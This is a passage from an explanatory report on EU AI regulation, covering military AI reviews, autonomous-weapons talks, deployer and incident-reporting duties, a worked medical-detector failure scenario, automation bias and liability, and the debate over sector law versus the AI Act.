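| European Defence Fund conditions | Yes, for projects that want the money | The European Commission, with independent experts |

The legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that all 27 member states have joined. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects.

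The last question about the targeting system depends on figures like those for the cancer detector. Suppose the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are rocket launchers. The software finds 45 of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles, or about 100. The software is right about 99% of the time, yet more than two-thirds of the targets it proposes are not launchers. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, so a reviewer should find out how long the officer has to check each proposal and what other information is available. An officer who has 20 seconds and only the same video is a weak safeguard against the software's mistakes.

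Article 36 has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, the Protocol does not define "means or method of warfare", so a state could decide that software which only proposes targets is neither, and skip the review. Second, an army at war may retrain its detector every week to keep up with new camouflage, and no legal office can repeat a full review that often. A state could address this by deciding in advance which changes need a new review, much as the maker of the cancer detector agrees its planned changes with a notified body.

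No international body examines the reviews, and states do not have to publish them.

Most technical testing takes place during procurement. The ministry writes its requirements into the contract and tests the product before accepting it. For aircraft, a military authority also certifies that they are safe to fly. The common European military airworthiness requirements bind only those states that have written them into national rules. A ministry can demand as much evidence as the AI Act would require, or more, but it can also accept less if it needs the system quickly.

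NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. A NATO review board helps allies put the principles into practice but cannot stop an ally from using a system. Four EU states (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are not in NATO.

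The European Defence Agency, through which member states cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper in 2025 on how to define, test and verify trustworthy military AI. The paper is useful to engineers who have no harmonised standard to follow, but the agency does not issue certifications.

### The European Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a common EU rule on military AI is a funding condition in Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which governs the European Defence Fund. The regulation bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. It also bars support for any product that international law prohibits.

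Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment. Before signing a grant agreement, the Commission screens the proposal with help from independent experts, including defence ethics specialists, and sends serious cases to a fuller assessment. It can add conditions to the agreement, and it must reject proposals that are ethically unacceptable.

The rule requires only that human control be possible, so a weapon with both a supervised mode and a fully autonomous one might pass. It refers to strikes against humans, and it is unclear whether that includes attacks on vehicles with crews inside. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures can still receive funding, and a state can use its own money to build a weapon the rule excludes.

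The screening happens early, when a project may be little more than a design. Experts can judge whether the plans include human control, but not whether an officer will have time to exercise it in combat. The public also sees too little of individual assessments to judge how strictly the Commission applies the rule.

### EU defence policy in 2026

EU policy on military AI in 2026 is mostly about funding and speed. The Apply AI Strategy includes defence measures, and the Commission's defence roadmap of October 2025 aimed for a European drone defence initiative to have its first capacity by the end of 2026. By early December, no proposal for common safety requirements for military AI appeared to be public.

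The Defence Fund's funding ban could lapse, because the fund belongs to the EU budget that ends in 2027. The Commission has proposed folding the fund into a larger European Competitiveness Fund, and the ban will continue only if the new law includes it.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems "without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding.

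The December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons, including a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) highlighted paragraphs in a later draft that prohibited the use of these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The later draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Some of these provisions resemble the AI Act's requirements on logging, transparency and robustness.

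The experts adopted their report on 4 September. According to the United Nations' machine transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair described agreement on what counts as such a weapon, on human judgement and control, and on measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia still saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

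Support for going further has grown. Speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, Brazil called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. During the review conference in November, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 in favour of a binding treaty.

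That was not enough, because the conference decides by consensus. It ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which the United States and others opposed, according to a news report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The two accounts are compatible, because states can draft a text without agreeing that it will bind anyone. The outcome creates no new legal duty for European manufacturers.

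### The dispute over the exclusion

Critics of the AI Act's military exclusion can point out that EU law will require documented data, logs and a risk file for software that sorts job applications, but not for software that proposes whom to attack. Member states that buy the same targeting system may test it in different ways, and some may rely on the seller instead of testing it themselves.

Deleting Article 2(3) would not work well, however. The Act requires providers to reduce risks to health and safety, a duty that makes little sense for a weapon's intended targets. Its authorities also rely on documents that armies have good reason to keep from an enemy. A narrower set of shared requirements, covering test data, error rates, logs and the time an officer has to decide, would avoid most of these problems.

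Defenders of the exclusion reply that states must remain in charge of their own defence and already answer to the law of war. The treaties support this argument more strongly for decisions about how to fight than for equipment testing, because the EU already has directives on defence procurement and on moving military products between member states. The airworthiness requirements also show that governments can agree on common technical rules and still decide for themselves what to adopt.

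The law of war applies to AI and, unlike the AI Act, allows individuals to be imprisoned for breaking it. But it prohibits indiscriminate attacks without setting an acceptable error rate, and a criminal court would struggle to convict an officer who reasonably trusted faulty software. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, while other states see gaps in accountability.

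Public information shows that outsiders have almost no way of checking Europe's weapons reviews, but not that the reviews are poor. This difficulty weakens the defenders' case more than the critics', because the defenders are asking the public to rely on those reviews. Member states could answer much of the criticism without giving up any powers if they published how they review AI weapons and let allies with security clearance examine the test results.

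## Overseeing a system in use and reporting incidents

Outside defence, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor how well it performs once it is in use, and the organisation that uses it has its own duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. A hospital using the cancer detector will have these duties from 2 August 2028. A factory will not have them for its robots, because machinery is in Section B, but it will have them from 2 December 2027 for software that allocates shifts according to workers' behaviour.

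The exemption for older systems also covers deployers. If the maker first sold its detector before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design, a private clinic that uses the detector has no Article 26 duties for it.

### A working routine for a hospital and a factory

The table applies the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* to both systems.

| Duty | Hospital with the cancer detector | Factory with shift-allocation software |
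|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Uses it only for screening, with scanners the maker supports | Uses it only for the kinds of work the provider describes |
| Assign competent people | Names a radiologist who can overrule the detector or switch it off | Names a manager who can change any allocation |
| Check the input data it controls | Checks image quality and scanner settings | Checks that sick leave does not count as missed shifts |
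| Monitor the system | Tracks alarms and missed cancers | Tracks who loses shifts and how often managers overrule the software |
| Keep the logs it controls | At least six months, longer if the purpose requires it | The same |
| Inform workers | Tells radiologists if the system also evaluates them | Tells workers and their representatives before first use |

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that an organisation chart does not prove that anybody oversees a system. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, the decisions that person may make, the triggers for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

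Deployers must tell the people affected about a system only if it is on the Annex III list and helps to make decisions about them. A hospital must therefore tell patients whom triage software ranks in its emergency department. The duty does not cover a woman whose mammogram the detector reads, although data protection or patients' rights law may require the hospital to tell her.

If the hospital has reason to think the detector may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the detector and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It therefore needs a plan for working without the detector. AI cut reading work by 44% in the MASAI trial, so a hospital that had reduced its staff to match would have about 79% more reading to do without the detector.

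### Staff training and effects on fundamental rights

The softened AI literacy duty in Article 4 also covers ordinary tools, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. When an organisation chooses how to help its staff understand AI, it must consider what they already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects. A hospital could run a short course on the detector's typical errors and record who attended.

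Despite this softer duty, Article 26 requires people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. Article 4 does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, so in a factory it covers the office chatbot but not the robot's person detector. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train the robot's operators.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and private providers of public services that use Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions healthcare as a public service, so a private hospital may have to do the assessment.

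A hospital therefore needs an assessment for its triage software but not for the cancer detector, which is high-risk under Article 6(1). A city needs none for its traffic lights, and a private manufacturer normally needs none for its shift software. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who could be harmed, who oversees the system and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, the deployer can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment.

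### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data while its system is in use. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) reports that legal commentators consider this duty and the incident reporting duty in Article 73 the strictest of their kind in any AI-specific law.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so a notified body can examine it before sale. In a useful plan, the provider states which figures it will collect, from which hospitals and how often, and which result will trigger an investigation. A provider that relies on complaints will miss any fault that users cannot see.

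The European Union dropped the idea of a binding template so that providers could adapt the monitoring plan to their own organisation. The Commission's guidance is due by 2 September 2027, only two months before the detector's maker plans to apply for its assessment. The maker can add the AI elements to the monitoring plan that medical device law already requires.

The maker depends on hospitals to learn which women turned out to have cancer. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", a phrase the two could easily interpret differently. The sales contract should specify what data the hospital will send and when.

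### Which incidents to report, and by when

A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for software that only advises people. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes harm that follows from an incorrect medical analysis, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. No final version appeared to be public by early December 2026.

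The table compares the deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* with those in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

| Incident | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days, also for an unexpected serious deterioration in health |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | No equivalent |
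| Serious threat to public health | No separate deadline | 2 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. The provider must report sooner if it has established that a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only on breaches of fundamental rights law. Device law governs other incidents. It requires a manufacturer to report a fault that led to death or serious harm, or one that might have, even if a doctor noticed it in time.

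Whether all AI incident rules should cover near misses is disputed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites Dixon and Frase, who want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, but warns that more reports mean more work for companies and authorities. The MDR covers near misses only if they could have had serious consequences.

Under the AI Act, the time limit can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If an ambulance control room waits ten days before telling the provider of its dispatch software about a serious injury, the provider may have only five days left to report it. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider first and then the authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that they should inform both at once. This would be better because it would take the control room little extra work and let the authority see whether the provider reports on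 time.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems take effect later, so in practice the reporting duty will probably begin when those rules do.

Articles 26, 72 and 73 do not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Makers of automated cars report incidents under the vehicle rules described earlier. Aviation rules have long gone further. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and others to report many dangerous occurrences within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Machinery makers must inform authorities when a product they have sold presents a risk. The coming AI requirements for machinery must add monitoring and incident reporting, but they need not require a factory to tell a robot's maker about a near miss.

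### A scanner upgrade weakens the detector

Suppose a hospital screens 25,000 women a year, of whom about 150 have cancer. On 1 June 2029 a technician installs new image-processing software on its scanners. The images look slightly different, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 94% to 88% without triggering an error message. Over a year, it would miss about 18 cancers instead of 9.

A fall in sensitivity from 94% to 88% is hard to distinguish from bad luck. The hospital might decide to investigate if the detector misses at least 15 of 150 cancers. A detector with 94% sensitivity would miss that many about 4% of the time, and one with 88% sensitivity about 81% of the time. The hospital would therefore need a year of screening and would still have almost a one-in-five chance of overlooking the fall. Complete figures would take longer, because some cancers missed by both the detector and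 the radiologists might not be found for up to two years.

The detector's maker can collect cases faster by pooling results from several hospitals. If ten hospitals of this size install the same scanner software, they will together screen 150 women with cancer in about five weeks. The maker has to know which hospitals have upgraded, so its monitoring should record the scanner's software version with each result.

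The hospital can get an even earlier warning by counting alarms, because it can do this before it knows who has cancer. The detector normally flags about 111 of every 2,000 women. If it flags only 80 in the month after the upgrade, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A steady number of alarms would be less informative, since false alarms could rise while correct ones fell.

The best check takes place before the upgrade. If the hospital has kept the raw scanner data from women with known cancers, the scanner's supplier can process them with the new software. The hospital and the detector's maker can then compare results for the same tumours within days, without putting any patient at risk.

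In this case nobody does that check, but the hospital notices the drop in alarms.

| Date in 2029 | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Hospital | Installs the scanner upgrade |
| 2 July | Hospital | Sees the drop, suspends the detector, and informs its maker and the market surveillance authority |
| 9 July | Maker | Tests known cancers with the new image processing and confirms the fall to 88% |
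| By 17 July | Maker | Reports to the medical device authority, counting 15 days from the hospital's message |
| As soon as possible | Maker | Warns other hospitals with the same scanner software and prepares a correction |

By 2 July, the upgrade has probably caused the detector to miss less than one extra cancer, compared with nine over a full year. Radiologists should still reread June's mammograms without the detector. If they find that a delayed diagnosis has led to an unexpected serious deterioration in a woman's health, the maker has ten days to report it.

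The hospital should notice first, because it knows about the upgrade. If the detector's instructions did not allow the new scanner software, the hospital should not have used the two together.

The maker has to file a separate report under the AI Act only if the fault also breached fundamental rights law. This could happen if the detector now missed far more cancers in one ethnic group and the difference amounted to unlawful discrimination. The hospital's position is less clear, because Article 26 does not contain the exception for medical devices. If its country has separate authorities for AI and medical devices, a cautious hospital would report a serious incident to both.

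### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on automation bias that give reason to doubt that the hospital's radiologists would find the cancers the weakened detector misses.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work.

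In another experiment, closer to the scanner problem, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the same rates applied in the hospital, radiologists would overlook about 11 of the 18 cancers the weakened detector misses in a year, instead of about 5. The experiment was small and included unusually many errors. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers overall, so a good detector's benefit can outweigh this bias, but radiologists are a much weaker safeguard once the detector has deteriorated without their knowledge.

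Training may not solve the problem. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the programme helped. Another experiment found that incorrect advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. This suggests that AI is not uniquely persuasive, but a widely used system can repeat the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals.

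Doctors also see too few cases to judge a system's overall performance. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Besides doctors who review individual results, a hospital needs someone to analyse the system's overall performance.

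### Whether doctors lose skill

If a hospital suspends its detector, its radiologists must be able to work without it. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the consistent fall across centres pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

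Zhou is more cautious. The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, the patients differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

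| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the "after" result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding such a polyp. So a lasting fall as large as the Polish study's estimate of 31% is unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret, because some did few examinations in the last phase and all gained experience during the trial.

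Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors still used AI for some patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a hospital that has just suspended its detector, because its radiologists would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

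The effect may also differ for people who learn with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

A hospital can measure the problem directly by having radiologists regularly read some mammograms before they see the detector's result. Sánchez proposes such checks, along with tracking how often doctors overrule the AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated them as safety indicators.

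### Fines

Member states set the penalties within limits in Article 99 of the AI Act. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence. The same limits apply to most breaches by providers. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the detector's maker is a medium-sized company with a turnover of €20 million, it can be fined at most €600,000.

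The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps. It also made suppliers liable to these fines if they breach their duties to cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on their products. A model supplier now risks a fine if it refuses to make the required written agreement.

The AI literacy duty and the fundamental rights assessment are not among the duties that carry the €15 million fine, so the consequences of breaching them depend more on national law. Each member state also decides how far it will fine public bodies, so a public hospital could escape a fine that a private one would have to pay. Article 99 does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, which are subject to penalties under sector and national law instead.

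### Compensation for people harmed

Under the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, people injured by defective software placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after sale because of their updates or their failure to provide a necessary safety update.

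Suppose the detector missed a woman's cancer in June 2029, and the cancer had spread by the time a doctor found it. She would have to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. The maker might blame the scanner upgrade, but if the detector was also defective, another company's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes her. The detector could be defective if its instructions listed the new scanner software as compatible. The scanner's supplier may also be liable.

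The directive helps her obtain evidence. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant documents, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the detector was defective if the maker refuses, or if she shows that the detector broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act's accuracy rules could therefore cost the maker money even if no authority has fined it. The maker can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

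Proving the link will often be harder, because her cancer might have spread even with an earlier diagnosis. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that the link is likely, and the maker must then disprove it.

The directive does not normally make a hospital liable for a product it only uses, so a claim against it would depend on national law, which usually requires proof of negligence. Her case would be much stronger if the hospital had seen the drop in alarms and ignored it. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to Sánchez.

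She would generally have three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The maker and the hospital should therefore keep June's logs much longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months.

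## Whether AI safety rules belong in one law or in each sector's law

From August 2028, a hospital that uses the cancer detector will have duties under the AI Act, but a factory whose robot detects people will not. EU legislators created this difference in spring 2026, when they agreed to keep medical devices in Section A of the Act's Annex I and move machinery to Section B. Their decision was part of a larger dispute over whether the EU should write AI safety rules once, in a general law, or separately for each kind of product.

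### How machinery left and medical devices stayed

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 kept the Act general and would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and guidance were ready. Taylor Wessing notes that the legislators set fixed dates instead.

Parliament wanted a bigger change. Health Action International, a health policy non-profit, reports in its briefing *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that compromise amendments in two parliamentary committees would have deleted Section A and moved medical devices to Section B. Parliament adopted its negotiating position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), on 26 March. Olbrechts writes in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026) that under this position device makers would still have had to meet requirements on data, logging and human oversight, but through device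 law. Olbrechts is a director at MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, which supported Parliament.

The Council, which represents the member states, wanted devices to follow both laws in parallel. MedTech Europe (2026) reports that a negotiating session on 28 April failed. The two sides reached a deal on the night of 6 May. They had little time, because the original high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August.

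The Council won on medical devices, but the AI rules for machinery moved into machinery law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the treatment of industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany". MedTech Europe is a disappointed lobby group, but its explanation is plausible because Germany has Europe's largest machine-building industry. It can't be the whole explanation, because the German device makers' association, BVMed, also asked for AI requirements to be "legally integrated" into device law and did not get its way.

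The Commission must still write similar rules into machinery law, so MedTech Europe is only partly right to call the result for industry an "exemption".

### The argument for sector law

Device makers argue that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system apart from the product it belongs to. Olbrechts gives the example of a continuous glucose monitor that uses AI. The danger of a wrong reading depends on the rest of the device, for instance on whether it controls an insulin pump or only displays a number that the patient can check. The same reasoning applies to the factory robot, where the danger of failing to detect a person depends on the arm's speed and on whether a separate scanner stops the arm.

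This is a good reason to have product specialists assess the AI, but a weaker one for moving devices to Section B, because under Section A the medical notified body already assesses the AI together with the rest of the device.

The industry's other main argument is that adding the AI Act to device law takes extra time and money. According to MedTech Europe, the addition does not make devices safer, but it increases paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) also complain of overlapping rules for medical software. Olbrechts says that a separate procedure for the AI in cancer-detecting pathology software would duplicate existing checks without adding a meaningful one.

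However, Team-NB, whose members carry out the assessments, points out that the AI Act has always provided for one integrated procedure and that the Omnibus did not change this. It also says developers would face the same requirements in either section. The requirements apply directly in Section A, and would become part of device law's general safety and performance requirements after a move to Section B.

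The stronger form of the complaint is Team-NB's warning that notified bodies may have to get a new designation under the AI Act if devices stay in Section A, and that some may decide not to apply. Moving devices to Section B could spare them that procedure, which might shorten the queue for manufacturers, but these bodies would still need to hire AI experts. Olbrechts concedes that many of them lack the necessary skills and wants AI-specific criteria for designating them, so they would probably face a new check under either approach.

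### The argument for a general law

Health Action International objects that moving medical devices to Section B would keep their "high-risk" label but remove any meaningful high-risk duties. Article 2(2) of the AI Act supports this objection for the period right after the move, because the Act's requirements would stop applying to devices at once, while the replacements would apply only after the Commission had written them.

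Olbrechts accepts that this gap is a real risk and wants the Commission to put specific AI requirements into device law quickly, with clear dates. The German Medical Association (2026) asks for a firmer guarantee, that the move not take effect until the new acts on both devices that contain AI and the use of AI systems are in effect. Otherwise it expects legal uncertainty and less safety for patients. Its condition would close the gap completely. The condition would also place very little burden on manufacturers if the Commission worked as fast as they hope, so their response to it would be a fair test of whether they want different rules or fewer rules.

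The doctors' mention of AI use matters because medical device law mainly regulates manufacturers. The new machinery rules do not have to include duties for deployers. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, the AI Act would no longer require a hospital to oversee the detector or suspend it when it seems dangerous.

Someone can support these rules without minding which law contains them. Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, considers the AI Act's article on human oversight "completely needed" and wants more explicit transparency rules than device law has. Gilbert warns against a long hiatus for such requirements, but says the best outcome would be a single package that works better in practice.

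Supporters of a general law also fear that one exemption will lead to another. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit), in which medical devices would leave the AI Act through the reform of device law. Events so far support the prediction. On the day of the May deal, MedTech Europe contrasted the outcome for its sector with that for industrial AI and named the device reform as the place to continue pressing its case.

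Section A originally listed twelve laws and now lists eleven, because machinery was removed. Removing the two medical device regulations as well would leave nine, on products such as toys, lifts and gas appliances. The Act would still apply directly to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, but to few of the products in which an AI failure is most likely to injure someone.

### How much the laws overlap

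In recital 37 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council state that the AI Act complements sector law without duplicating it, but in recital 42 they accept that it might overlap with machinery law. If machinery were a special case, medical device law should cover noticeably less of what the AI Act requires than machinery law does. The table compares the two sectors' laws.

| AI Act requirement | Medical Device Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
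|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Covered | Covered |
| Technical documentation and instructions | Covered | Covered |
| Training data and bias | Partly: clinical data must represent the intended patients | Not covered |
| Logging | Traces the device, not the software's decisions | Covered for the decisions of safety software |
| Human oversight | Partly: the design must reduce users' mistakes | Covered for machines that learn |
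| Accuracy | Largely covered by clinical evidence | No specific rule, though the machine must be safe |
| Security against attacks | Partly: unauthorised access | Partly: corruption of safety software and data |

Both laws cover much of the list, but they leave different gaps. Machinery law covers logging and human control better because legislators wrote it in 2023 with learning machines in mind. Manufacturers of medical devices must present clinical evidence, so device law is stronger on accuracy. The contrast between the two recitals is therefore hard to justify by the amount of overlap.

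Recital 37 is easier to defend if "duplicating" means doing the same work twice. The detector's maker can combine its paperwork and assessments, so two laws can cover the same subject without adding much work. But the legislators evidently expected some double work, because otherwise they would have had no reason to let the Commission limit AI Act duties where sector law gives equivalent protection.

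The overlap acknowledged in recital 42 is real, but the legislators could have addressed it by using the same power for machinery. The Commission would then have removed the overlapping duties one by one, and the rules on training data, which machinery law lacks, would have stayed. Instead, the legislators moved machinery to Section B, which removed all the direct duties, and told the Commission to write equivalents.

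A better reason for treating the two sectors differently is that machinery law already contains some rules for machines that learn, while device law has no comparable rules. The machinery rules will protect workers if the Commission is late. E-HEALTH-COM (2026) reports that the German electrical industry association ZVEI expects device law to need few additions, because it already covers much of the AI Act. The table supports this view for risk management and accuracy, but much less for logging and bias.

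### The proposal to move medical devices

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, would move both device regulations to Section B. The Commission adopted it on 16 December 2025, about a month after an Omnibus proposal that left devices in Section A, so it was asking the same legislators for two different arrangements at once.

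The AI change is a small part of a broad reform. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) describes the reform's purpose as reducing regulatory burdens on manufacturers. The Commission argues in the recital on AI that applying both laws "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation". CPME, which represents European doctors, reprints the recital in *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026).

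Member states are less united than the Council's position in May suggested. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report, records that several delegations support a single framework for devices with AI. Some want to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices. By June, member states' health officials had almost finished a first reading of the proposal, but delegations still had to discuss how much of the EU's cybersecurity law to carry over.

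A power to set requirements is weaker than the obligation with a set date that machinery received. The German Medical Association's demand for a fixed sequence suggests that the Commission's proposal would allow the move before the new requirements are in place.

The rest of the reform matters too, because it would change the law that is supposed to take over the AI rules. TÜV-Verband complains in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission wants to abolish most unannounced audits of manufacturers and reduce other checks. Several Council delegations were also cautious about the combined effect of some of the simplifications.

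Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. That day, in *MDR-Reform*, the German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland welcomed improvements in how device law and the AI Act fit together, while TÜV-Verband warned of exemptions from the Act. The two disagree about whether the change is good but agree on its direction, which is fairly convincing evidence that the committee wants the Act to apply less directly to devices. Neither reaction shows whether the committee backed a full move to Section B or set a deadline for replacement rules. Those details will determine how much protection patients lose, if any.

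In June, Parliament was aiming for a vote by all its members in early 2027. The Council must also agree on its position before the two can negotiate. If they finish by the end of 2027 and the move takes effect at once, the AI Act's high-risk rules might never apply directly to medical devices, because those rules start only in August 2028. The Commission would have about seven months to write replacements by then. It has two years to do the same for machinery, and had apparently published no draft after four months.

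### What the cost estimates measure

Several well-known estimates of the AI Act's costs date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They come from the Commission's impact assessment, the study that supported it, and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Pharma Deutschland gives a figure for the savings from the device reform.

| Estimate | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, one high-risk system | €6,000–7,000 to comply and €3,000–7,500 for verification | An average system worth about €170,000 |
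| Supporting study, quality management | €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain | A company that starts with no such system |
| Center for Data Innovation, whole economy | €31 billion over five years | Extra costs of 17% on AI spending generally |
| Pharma Deutschland, device reform | €3.3 billion saved each year | The whole reform, not only its AI part |

The Commission's two amounts total 5% to 9% of the price of an average system. The think tank's total is high largely because it includes AI that the Act barely regulates. If only a tenth of AI spending went to high-risk systems, which fits the Commission's expectations, the same method would give about €3 billion.

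Quality management is the largest cost for a single company and the one that varies most between sectors. A start-up that sells recruitment software may have to build a quality system from scratch and recover the cost from one product. A device maker only has to extend the system it already has, so the study's figure greatly overstates its extra cost.

None of these figures measures how much a company would save if sector law imposed the same requirements, which is the point in dispute. The detector's maker would still have to test sensitivity, look for bias and keep logs, so it would save only on legal advice, paperwork and perhaps waiting time. A company that expects to save much more is probably counting on weaker requirements.

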